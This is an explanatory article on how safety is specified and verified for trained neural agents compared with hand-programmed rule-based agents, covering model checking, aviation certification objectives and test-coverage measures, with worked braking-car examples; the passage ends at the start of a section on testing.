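# Neural agents and hand-programmed agents: what changes for specification and safety assurance

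## What is a neural agent, and how does it differ from a programmed one?

In computer science, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. Engineers can write explicit code or rules for making that choice, which gives a programmed agent, or leave it to a trained neural network, which gives a neural agent. Researchers have built driving controllers and aircraft collision-avoidance systems both ways, and the two kinds can be hard to tell apart from their behavior. The difference matters when someone has to argue that the agent is safe, because they will want to examine how it chooses its actions.

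Take a car that must stop for a vehicle standing in its lane. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a slightly more general task, in which the car ahead may also be moving. Their written rule lets the car pick any acceleration as long as a safety condition holds. If the condition fails, the car brakes. For a car that holds its speed behind a stationary vehicle, the condition comes down to

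gap > v²/(2b) + vT + L

where v is the speed, b the braking the car can always achieve, T the longest time between two decisions and L the length of a car. (The gap runs between the same point on each car, which is why L appears.) Suppose, for illustration, a speed of 20 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared, half a second between decisions and a car 5 metres long. The terms are then 40, 10 and 5 metres. With a gap of 60 metres the car may carry on until the next decision, and with 50 it must brake.

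An engineer can read every term of this rule. Someone who doubts that the car can brake that hard on a wet road knows which number to question, and can change it without changing the rest of the rule.

Prebet and colleagues also trained a neural network for the job in a highway simulator. It takes in the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others, and outputs a score each for braking, idling and accelerating. The surrounding software picks the action with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the lower speed. An engineer can read the list of inputs, the names of the outputs and every number in between. But none of those numbers is labelled as a stopping distance or a reaction time, and nothing guarantees that any of them functions as one.

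The network was unsafe. Prebet and colleagues checked it against the condition they had proved sufficient, and they count 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment, including one they illustrate that braking could have avoided. This is one network from one training run, so it tells us little about how good other networks could be. Showing that it was unsafe took a specialised proof tool and 3.6 hours of computation, whereas a reviewer could have started checking the written rule by hand.

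### The loop between agent and environment

The environment is whatever the agent's actions affect, such as the road, the car's own motion, and the vehicle ahead. A policy is the function from an agent's observations to its action (some papers call it a "protocol function"). The agent and environment form a closed loop because each action changes the next observation.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) both use an emergency-braking system that shows the loop clearly. The system's state is the distance d to a stopped obstacle and the car's speed v. Every 0.05 seconds, the distance falls by 0.05v and the speed falls by 0.05a, where the deceleration a depends on the braking force that a network computes from an image and the speed. If the network brakes a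 little too weakly, the car is closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it should be when the network computes the next braking force. The car can therefore hit the obstacle even if each output looks reasonable on its own.

For this reason, checking the network alone establishes little about whether the agent is safe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that in earlier work that tested only whether certain inputs led to certain outputs, a human designer chose those properties. It adds that without a model of how the environment responds, it is unclear which outputs should count as safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) likewise treats closed-loop interaction as what distinguishes verifying these policies from ordinary neural network verification.

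Researchers who want proofs write the loop down as a small mathematical object, with three definitions:

- An agent is a pair (*Act*, π): a set of actions and a policy π that assigns an action to each state.
- An environment is a pair (*S*, *t*): a set of states and a transition function *t*. Given a state *s* and an action *a*, it returns a set *t*(*s*, *a*) of possible next states.
- A system is an agent, an environment and a set *I* of initial states.

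A run of the system starts in a state in *I* and moves from each state *s* to some member of *t*(*s*, π(*s*)). The transition function *t* returns a set because the agent's action seldom fully determines the next state. In FrozenLake, a small game popular with verification researchers, an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. An agent that chooses "down" may slide down or to either side, and *t* returns all three outcomes, so one starting tile can lead to many different runs.

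The branching model attaches no probabilities to its branches, so a proof has to cover all of them, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* instead models the environment stochastically, so its result is a probability. This choice affects how to interpret a result. A crash with odds of one in a billion refutes a safety claim in the branching model, but in the stochastic model it appears as a very small probability.

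The agent described so far sees the whole state and remembers nothing. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025), each agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and may carry a memory from step to step. Its policy maps an observation and a memory to an action and an updated memory. The paper also allows several agents in one environment, which makes a multi-agent system. The next state then depends on all the agents' actions, so predicting what one agent will encounter requires knowing what the others do.

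These definitions also fit a programmed agent, because the policy π is a function and the definitions don't specify how it was produced. The researchers who built the models do distinguish the two kinds of agent. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) describes the older formalisms as well suited to agents "directly realised by programmers", and contrasts these agents with systems in which machine learning synthesises components from data. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) says a key limitation of earlier checking methods was that they required a system written in an agent programming language, which excluded neural networks. The two kinds of agent therefore differ in the form of their policies, which changes the work of analysing them.

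### What a ReLU network computes, and how training sets it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed function. In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, those between input and output, that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each hidden unit is therefore either off or linear, so the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions and the output follows a single linear formula within each.

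A made-up network with a single hidden unit shows how this works and how it goes wrong. The inputs are the gap d and the speed v. The hidden unit computes max(0, 3v − d), which is the score for braking. The score for holding speed is always 5. At 20 metres per second, the network brakes whenever the gap is below 55 metres, the same threshold as the written rule. At 30 metres per second, it brakes only when the gap is below 85 metres. At that speed the car needs 90 metres to stop and 5 more for its own length, so it hits the obstacle.

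Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, but a single unit provides only one straight line. More units add more bends, and with enough of them the network can follow the curve closely. However, each added bend makes it harder to say where the bends lie. With 100 hidden units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of units being on or off. Most never occur, and nobody can tell which ones do by reading the weights.

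Training is the procedure that sets the weights. When people train from examples, they supply pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct ones. If nearly all the examples came from cars travelling at about 20 metres per second, the one-unit network above would fit them well, and its failure at 30 metres per second would not show up in the training error.

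Training from reward, or reinforcement learning, needs no correct answers. The agent acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In one FrozenLake set-up, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and falling into a hole ends the attempt. No one tells the agent to avoid holes. If it learns to avoid them, it does so because a fall ends the chance of reward. The highway network of Prebet and colleagues also learned by this general method, with a different reward.

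### Where the network sits

In the examples so far, the network chooses the action. This is the simplest design, and the one in which the whole decision is encoded in the weights, where it is hard to inspect.

Engineers can instead use a network for perception and a program for decisions. Akintunde and colleagues call this a neural-symbolic agent and give the example of an autonomous vehicle in which a network interprets the camera images and ordinary control logic works out the steering angle. The decision logic stays readable, but the network that produces its inputs is harder to understand. Even a correct braking rule will brake at the wrong time if it receives the wrong distance.

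It is not always obvious whether an agent is neural or programmed. Akintunde and colleagues analyse two aircraft whose collision-avoidance networks advise the pilots to climb or descend. In their model, the pilot is the agent, the network's advice is what the pilot perceives, and the pilot's permitted responses are the programmed part. One could equally treat the network as the agent and the pilot as part of the environment. The aircraft would fly the same way, but a claim that "the agent" is safe would then be about the network instead of the pilot, so readers need to know which model the claim refers to.

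A network can also be trained to imitate an existing controller. The standard example is aircraft collision avoidance. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) cites 2018 work by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen on using deep networks to compress such a system. Unlike the other designs, imitation lets engineers check the network against the original controller, which gives the intended output for any input, and treat each disagreement as a possible error. Even if the two agree on a large sample of inputs, they may still disagree on inputs that weren't tested.

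Agents built on large language models are also neural agents in the broad sense. A network computes the next step from text, and that step may be a command to run or a call to another program. The software usually samples the output from a probability distribution, so the same observation can lead to different actions, and the policy is better thought of as assigning a probability to each action. The definitions above cover this case with little adjustment.

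The proofs are harder to extend to large networks. In the benchmark suite on which Akinwande and colleagues test their closed-loop method, the cruise-control network has five layers of 20 units, and the widest hidden layer in the suite has 500. They say that current solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes that real autonomy applications need. Verification scales better for networks checked on their own, outside any loop. Kouvaros reports that his group's tool went from handling a few thousand units to millions in four years. Language models have billions of weights and work over long exchanges. A theorem about a small controller is no evidence about them, and most of the methods in this field were made for small controllers.

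### Specification, verification and assurance

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the braking car, it might be that the distance to the obstacle never reaches zero. Verification means checking the system against that statement, by proof where possible. Kouvaros describes the main technique, model checking, as establishing whether a model of the system satisfies a logical formula that encodes the specification. In Hosseini and colleagues' version, the system passes only if every run from every initial state satisfies the formula. A run that violates it is called a counterexample.

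Assurance is the whole body of argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, including evidence on questions that no proof about a model can settle, such as whether the model is right. The written description of the highway task used by Prebet and colleagues treats "brake" as a deceleration, but in the simulator's default configuration the action lowers a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore responds to "brake" by setting the target to 15 and speeding up. Their proof was correct for the written description but did not apply to the agents that came with the case study, so they had to train new ones under a configuration that matched the description.

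Most specifications for agents also involve time, and three phrases express nearly all of the timing. "Always" means at every step from now on, as in "the distance always stays above zero". "Eventually" means at some step, with no deadline, as in "the car eventually stops". "Within k steps" puts a limit on either, as in "the car stops within k steps" or "the car stays clear of the obstacle throughout the first k steps". A requirement with such a limit is called a bounded property. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds, a property with k = 100 covers the first five seconds of driving and doesn't constrain what happens after that.

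The phrases also differ in how they can be refuted. A single finite run that ends in a crash refutes "always safe", but refuting "eventually stops" takes an infinite run, such as one that repeats a cycle of states forever, because after any finite run the car might still stop. Neither phrase is enough alone. A parked car satisfies "always safe", and a car that stops an hour later, on the far side of the obstacle, satisfies "eventually stops". Akinwande and colleagues therefore verify pairs of requirements, one to reach a goal and one to avoid unsafe states on the way.

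Much of the research is limited to bounded properties because, as Kouvaros reports, no algorithm can decide every question of unbounded reachability for closed-loop systems with neural components. A particular unbounded property may still be provable, and for the written braking rule Prebet and colleagues proved one that holds however long the trip lasts.

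## How is a hand-programmed agent shown to be safe?

A single braking rule is short enough to prove safe on paper, but agents for vehicles and spacecraft contain many rules, which can interfere with one another. For example, a lorry joining a convoy has to request permission, wait for a gap, change lane and hand its steering to the computer in the right order, even if a message arrives late or the driver touches a pedal. Someone who reads each rule separately may miss a case where two of them interact badly. Researchers have therefore designed programming languages for agents, together with tools that check every way a program can run.

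### Beliefs, goals and plans

Many of these languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are the facts it currently stores, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms come from a theory of human reasoning, but in the program each one names an ordinary data structure that an engineer can print.

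The engineer writes plans of the form "on this event, if this condition holds, do these actions". Two made-up plans for the braking car might read:

```
on +obstacle   if not driver_braking   do brake
on -obstacle   if not driver_braking   do resume_speed
```

The plus sign means that a belief is added, and the minus sign that it is removed. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses a BDI language called GWENDOLEN, whose plans have the same three parts.

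Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. At that speed, the written rule requires a gap of more than 55 metres. Separate software, which Dennis and colleagues call an abstraction engine, turns the measured distance into a yes-or-no belief. When the gap shrinks from 56 metres to 54, it adds the belief *obstacle*. The program then goes through what *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) calls a reasoning cycle. It updates its beliefs, registers the event +obstacle, collects the plans with that trigger and checks their conditions. The driver's foot is off the brake, so the first plan qualifies and becomes an intention, and the car brakes. When the vehicle ahead pulls away, the belief disappears and the second plan restores the speed.

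### Running the code through every order of perceptions

A sensible requirement for this program is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it eventually brakes or it believes the driver is braking. (The program leaves the braking to a driver who is already doing it, hence the second half.) In the notation that Dennis and colleagues use, this is

□(**B** obstacle → ◇(**A** brake ∨ **B** driver_braking))

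where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", **B** means that the agent holds the belief, and **A** means that the action was the last one the agent took.

A program model checker runs the actual program through all possible sequences of events, whereas a tester would try only some. The checker for GWENDOLEN, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine that can save the program's state, follow one possibility, then go back and follow the next. Dennis and colleagues replace the sensors with randomly chosen perceptions, and the checker follows every possible choice.

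The car has two perceptions, each present or absent, so there are four combinations per cycle. The number of possible sequences grows without limit, but there are at most 12 distinct states, because there are four combinations of beliefs and three possibilities for the last action (brake, resume speed, or nothing yet). Once a run returns to a state that the checker has already explored, the checker doesn't need to follow that path any further, so a finite search can establish whether a claim holds for all future time.

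The two-line program fails the check, and the counterexample runs as follows:

1. An obstacle comes into range while the driver is braking. The condition on the first plan is false, so the agent does nothing.
2. The driver releases the brake. The agent still believes there is an obstacle, but the belief is no longer new, so there is no event to trigger the first plan.
3. The perceptions stay the same from then on, and the agent never brakes.

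An engineer who sees this run can go straight to the first line. The remedy is a third plan:

```
on -driver_braking   if obstacle   do brake
```

With this plan added, the program passes, provided each cycle finishes before the perceptions change again.

The cruise-control agent that Dennis and colleagues published has a similar omission. It brakes when the driver starts to brake, or when the gap becomes unsafe and the driver is not already braking. It has no plan for a driver who releases the brake while the gap is still unsafe, so the car's behavior then depends on the underlying software. They proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and the omission does not violate that property. A reader can find the omission in the listing of about 25 lines, but a checker will report it only if someone writes down a requirement about braking.

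### From believing the road is safe to being safe

Dennis and colleagues deliberately prove only that the agent never accelerates when it believes the gap is unsafe, which is a weaker claim than that the car never crashes. Proving the stronger claim would require a model of the world, and users may never see the assumptions in that model.

An earlier proof partly closes the gap for the cruise control. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars obeying a certain distance formula do not collide, using an earlier version of the tool that Prebet and colleagues used. Verification with AJPF showed that the agent accelerates only when it holds the belief *safe*. The remaining step is to show that the agent holds this belief only when the formula is true, which depends on the sensors and the software that evaluates the formula. Dennis and colleagues assume that these work.

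### The satellite study

The most detailed example is a group of satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite has thrusters on three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster so that the agent can switch lines if one bursts. The agent must move to its assigned place in the formation and stay there.

The team had not written this program with verification in mind, and they had already tested it. In simulation, a second agent called the "gremlin" caused hardware failures at chosen moments. On a physical test rig, people pushed the satellites off course by hand.

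For the verification, the team set aside everything below the decision program. They read the abstraction engine's code and listed the beliefs it could add, such as that a thruster is broken or that the satellite is close to its position. Each time the agent acted, AJPF followed every combination of the beliefs they had chosen to vary. Dennis and colleagues report these results, among others, from a laptop:

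| Property | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position, if route planning and flying both succeed | Arrival, route plan | 33 | 10 s |
| It eventually believes it is in position or that a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | The same, plus failures of all three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes it is in position despite failures, if planning, flying and repairs succeed | The same, with failures of one thruster only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
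| The lead agent eventually believes that four satellites are in line, if all four respond | Messages from the four | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |

The time doesn't simply follow the number of states, because some states take more reasoning to generate than others.

The checks exposed faults that the tests had missed. The program mishandled a report of a newly broken thruster that arrived after it had aborted the manoeuvre, and a report that a repaired thruster had broken again. The team added plans for both. Such faults tend to escape testing because they depend on two events happening in an unlikely order.

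The results in the table depend heavily on their "if" clauses. "Flying succeeds" means that whenever the agent executes a route plan, it eventually believes it has arrived, which is much of what an operator would want to know. Dennis and colleagues argue that the condition is at least stated in the theorem, where a reader can object to it, rather than hidden inside a simulated world. For example, their proof that a search-and-rescue robot finds a buried person works only if the person stays still, and they had to state that as a premise.

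The method depends on how engineers write the program. The program has finitely many named states, so a requirement can mention *broken thruster* and the checker can look for it in the agent's beliefs. People can read the conditions in the plans and follow a counterexample line by line as a sequence of events. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents for a system's executive decisions, partly because they suit this kind of checking. It adds that AJPF runs offline, so it doesn't slow the agent in operation.

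### Checking a model of the system

The more common approach is to describe the system in a separate modelling language and check the description. For example, MCMAS, an open-source checker for multi-agent systems, takes a file that describes the agents and their environment in a language called ISPL (Costantini 2020, *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*). Kouvaros notes that specifications for multi-agent systems can cover what agents know and what strategies they have, as well as the order of events.

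The weak point is the step from program to description. According to Costantini, people usually do at least part of this step by hand, which takes expertise and doesn't guarantee a correct description. If an engineer modelled the two-line car program as "brakes whenever it believes there is an obstacle", the model would pass the check, but the car would still have its fault. This matters particularly for certification, where the evidence should be about the program that will actually run.

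A model is faster to check than the code itself. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies both approaches to a convoy in which a professional drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. AJPF took around 12 hours to check the code of one following vehicle, with simple stand-ins for everything around it. Uppaal, a checker for models with clocks, took less than 3 seconds per property on a hand-built model of a leader and three followers.

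The two tools checked different things, so their times are not directly comparable. The Uppaal model left out the agents' internal reasoning, and AJPF could not handle time. Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to show, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes it has the leader's agreement. They used Uppaal to check that joining the convoy takes between 50 and 90 seconds. They then proved that both sets of results hold for the whole system, as long as the stand-ins allow everything the real surroundings can do.

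Software can also do the translation. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues wrote a copilot agent in the language Soar and built a translator that turns Soar programs into models for the checker nuXmv. Izzo and colleagues compile their agents into models for PRISM, which calculates probabilities. The evidence then depends on the translator being correct, but engineers can check one translator carefully and use it for many programs.

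### Limits

Each extra yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations at every step, so ten give 1,024 and twenty give over a million. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and it affects even small models. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, checked a simulated taxi with one ride to complete and three fixed obstacles on a grid, which produced 25,465 states. Dennis and colleagues wanted to cover repairs to all three thrusters but could cover only one because the full version was too large.

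Kamali and colleagues had to leave two procedures out of the convoy program because AJPF could not verify any property with both included. One would have kept the convoy safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other would have dissolved the convoy after a permanent one. A convoy on a public road would presumably need both, so the verified program lacked some of its safety functions.

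Sensor errors are a separate problem that faster computers will not solve. The random perceptions include some odd reports, such as a driver braking and accelerating at the same time. Checking the agent against them shows how it responds to what it receives, but not whether that response suits the actual road. If the camera misses a parked car, the agent never acquires the belief *obstacle*, and the requirement "if it believes there is an obstacle, it eventually brakes" is true even as the car drives into it. Izzo and colleagues attach probabilities to perceptions so that a checker can calculate how likely an outcome is, but someone still has to supply those probabilities.

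The results also hold only for a simplified world. In the satellite study, reasoning takes no time, perceptions change only when the agent acts, and nobody sends corrupted or malicious messages. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, a proof that the car eventually brakes gives no information about T, which the written braking rule uses for the longest time between two decisions. Engineers need separate evidence for T.

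Developers must also decide which requirements to check. For aircraft, an obvious source is the Rules of the Air, which require, for example, two pilots approaching head-on to turn right. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says the rules run to about 15,000 words and that some passages are ambiguous, and considers it impractical to formalise them all. Webster and colleagues verified the decision agent of an unmanned aircraft against a subset of these rules. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this kind of analysis necessary but not sufficient for confidence in such aircraft.

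Explicit code becomes harder to review as it grows. The cruise-control program fits on a page, so a reviewer can keep all of it in mind. Nobody reads the whole of a million-line program, and its behaviour may surprise even the people who wrote it. Its advantage over a neural network is that engineers can still divide it into parts with stated jobs and read the part that matters, though they lose much of this advantage if they let the parts become tangled. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) treats a robot's GWENDOLEN agent as one component among several and uses AJPF to check that the agent satisfies its own contract.

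A proof also applies only to the program that was checked. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes agents that replace failing actions and repair their own plans, and it assumes that an agent generally has to be verified again after a plan changes. Costantini argues that checks before deployment are insufficient for agents that learn, and for open systems that agents can join or leave at any time.

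Kouvaros notes that this tradition assumes the checker knows how many agents there are. Open systems conflict with that assumption. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the agents, so in practice model checking handles only small systems. A result for four satellites does not automatically carry over to five. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that researchers had verified many protocols only for particular, limited numbers of agents, and develops a method that covers any number.

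The other assumption is that someone has written the agents in an agent programming language. This lets AJPF evaluate "believes there is an obstacle", because GWENDOLEN keeps a list of beliefs and the engineer put one called *obstacle* on it. A trained network that brakes for the same parked car has no such list.

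## What evidence is lost when the decision logic is a set of weights?

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is useful for seeing what readable code contributes to assurance because it lists the evidence item by item. It sets objectives that developers of airborne software must meet, with more at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, than at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure affects safety. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) asked which of these objectives a trained network could meet if its weights stayed fixed in operation.

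### Review and tracing

In a code review, an engineer reads the program and compares it with what it should do. A reviewer of the two-line braking program could ask what happens when the driver releases the brake, and find the missing plan without any tool. With a network, the reviewer can still learn something from reading the software that runs it, the training script, and the training data or reward. Someone who reads the FrozenLake reward will notice that it has no term for holes, but they won't learn whether the trained agent avoids them. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that traditional human review cannot establish whether the model itself is accurate or consistent. Tests can provide some of this evidence, but only for the inputs tested.

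Tracing connects each requirement to the code that implements it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes a two-way rule in which every requirement must lead to code and every line of code must lead back to a requirement. Engineers find missing functions by tracing forwards from the requirements, and find code that nobody asked for by tracing backwards from the code. In the braking program, the requirement to brake for an obstacle leads to particular plans, and each of those plans leads back to it.

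Trained weights have no such connections. The made-up network from the first section scores braking as max(0, 3v − d) and holding speed as 5. Its few numbers together determine what the car does at every speed, so none of them belongs to a requirement about motorways or one about towns. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the weights of realistic networks to specific functions. Developers can trace the training data to its origins, which may help explain a mistake but doesn't connect a requirement to particular weights.

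Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way around the problem. They treat the trained model as a detailed, "low-level" requirement, and the code then traces to it easily because the code only carries out the model's arithmetic. The difficulty moves up to the step between "brake in time" and the model. At Level D, the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so they conclude that a network can meet everything that applies. The conclusion is useful for minor functions, but it depends on how little the standard asks at that level. Levels A to C do have those objectives. (Standards bodies are working on an additional document for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which builds on DO-178C, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).)

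### Structural coverage and unintended functions

Even a complete set of tests based on requirements won't deliberately exercise a function that no requirement mentions. Suppose a programmer left a line in the braking program that makes it ignore obstacles in a workshop mode. No requirement mentions the mode, so no test switches it on. Developers therefore measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. The measurement shows that the workshop line never ran, and someone has to explain it or delete it.

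*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the coverage measures in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The most demanding measure DO-178B requires, for Level A only, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C retains. A decision is a logical expression that is true or false, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

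The table compares the measures on the decision "brake if the gap is too short (A) or the distance sensor reports a fault (B)". It is adapted from a comparison by Hayhurst and colleagues, which uses a decision of the same form. "TF" means A is true and B is false.

| Measure | Sufficient tests | A mistake these tests would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | TF | The car brakes all the time |
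| Decision coverage | TF, FF | The programmer left out B |
| Condition/decision coverage | TT, FF | The programmer wrote "and" for "or" |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | The car brakes only if exactly one of A and B is true |
| Multiple condition coverage | TT, TF, FT, FF | None in this decision |

The tests TF and FF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. FT and FF show the same for B. MC/DC can still miss a serious mistake, as the fourth row shows, but it takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, that is at least 37 tests against about 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions this large occur, but rarely. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of some 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five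 Level A avionics units. About four fifths of the expressions had a single condition, and two had 36 or more.

The code that runs a ReLU network is little more than this:

```
for each layer
    for each unit in the layer
        total = constant
        for each input to the unit
            total = total + weight * input
        output = max(0, total)
```

A single input runs every line of the network's code. The only decision that depends on the data is whether a unit's total exceeds zero, and one input will usually turn some units on and leave others off, which covers both outcomes. This decision has one condition, so the same input also achieves MC/DC. *DeepXplore* (2017) measured line coverage for fifteen networks, including image classifiers, malware detectors and driving networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100 per cent of the code in each.

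A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective and learn almost nothing about the network's decision logic. If a network had learned to ignore obstacles in a workshop, it would run the same lines of code there as on the road, so no unexecuted line would reveal the fault.

Different inputs switch on different units. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns of 100 hidden units would take some 4 × 10¹⁶ years at a million tests a second. A network with few inputs can produce far fewer patterns. If a single hidden layer receives only the gap and the speed, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, few enough for a tester to check. With ten inputs the limit is about 19 trillion, and with 100 or more (a small camera image has thousands) it is the full 2¹⁰⁰.

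Testing each pattern once would still not be enough, because the chosen action can change while the pattern stays the same. In the one-unit network at 20 metres per second, the unit switches on when the gap falls below 60 metres, but the car brakes only below 55.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. It is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most about a third of the units in any network, and only 0.3 per cent in one of them. Neuron coverage can at least distinguish between test sets that have the same code coverage.

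The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same network has 67 per cent coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent at 0.75. *DeepXplore* used 0.75 for the comparison with code. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to full coverage. It adds that unusual cases can still produce new behaviour after coverage reaches 100 per cent.

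Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neural networks. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one version, sign-sign coverage, which checks whether a change of sign in one unit can independently change the sign of a unit in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that measures MC/DC and five other kinds of coverage, and applies it to networks including TaxiNet, which is for taxiing aircraft. But the resemblance to MC/DC in code is mostly formal. In code, an engineer knows what should happen when a condition such as "the gap is too short" changes, whereas no requirement states what should happen when unit 47 of a network changes sign.

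Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults, which could still make coverage useful. They used 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer a car, and altered images to make the networks fail while also increasing coverage. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding defects in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

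Their defects were successful adversarial attacks, meaning small deliberate changes to an image that change the network's output. Ordinary errors might follow a different pattern, so Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used natural images with five networks, and they also found no correlation between coverage and faults. Earlier studies had looked more promising. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests this was likely because they searched for adversarial examples, which are so common that the search itself probably found them, whatever the coverage.

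Newer measures also have problems. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined Neural Coverage, a leading measure of how widely the units' outputs spread. Adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests strictly more. The measure's proponents suggested counting only the tests that raise the score, but the total then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered it by up to 10.42 per cent. They add that the field has no comprehensive benchmark of real network faults, so it is hard to establish which measure works best.

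Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that the diversity of the test images predicted faults better than any coverage measure they tried, and measuring it required no access to the network. Kim and colleagues report that fault detection correlates strongly with how well the tests cover combinations of input features. These measures can help a tester choose images, but they don't replace the search for unintended functions.

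Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that ordinary code coverage may not predict defects either. This weakens the case for using code coverage as a score, but it matters less in aviation, where engineers use coverage to find lines that no test ran. Coverage exposes the workshop line in the braking program whether or not programs with high coverage have fewer bugs overall. An engineer who finds a unit that never switches on has no comparable line to read.

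### Finding a fault and judging a change

When the model checker found that the two-line program failed to brake, the counterexample led to a particular line. When a network fails, the engineer often has only an input and a wrong output. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the notion of a fault "elusive" in networks. They group similar wrong outputs, assume that each group has one cause, and count each group as a fault. This lets them estimate the number of faults but doesn't show them what to repair. Kim and colleagues note that developers also count unsuitable training settings and mistakes in the model's code as faults, so the problem may lie outside the weights.

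The one-unit network shows why a repair is awkward even when every number is visible. It brakes when the gap is below 3v − 5. At 30 metres per second that is 85 metres, but the written rule requires 110. Changing the 3 to a 4 raises the threshold to 115 metres and fixes this failure, but at 20 metres per second the car now brakes at 75 metres when 55 would be enough. The fault isn't in any single number. Changing the 3 to 5.5 and the 5 to 55 gives the right threshold at both speeds. At 40 metres per second, however, the car would then brake at 165 metres when the written rule requires 185.

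By contrast, the plan that repaired the programmed car runs only when the driver releases the brake and the agent believes there is an obstacle, so an engineer can list the situations in which the car will now act differently. The new plan could still interact badly with the others, but the engineer can see which ones depend on the same beliefs and check those first.

Retraining typically changes many weights at once. A developer can run the old and new networks on the same inputs and compare their actions, but the comparison covers only those inputs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining on new operational data can improve a model but also raises new certification questions. One is how much of the earlier test evidence still applies.

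### How much can testing show?

Testing doesn't require readable logic, so it might seem able to replace the missing evidence. A short calculation shows how far it can go.

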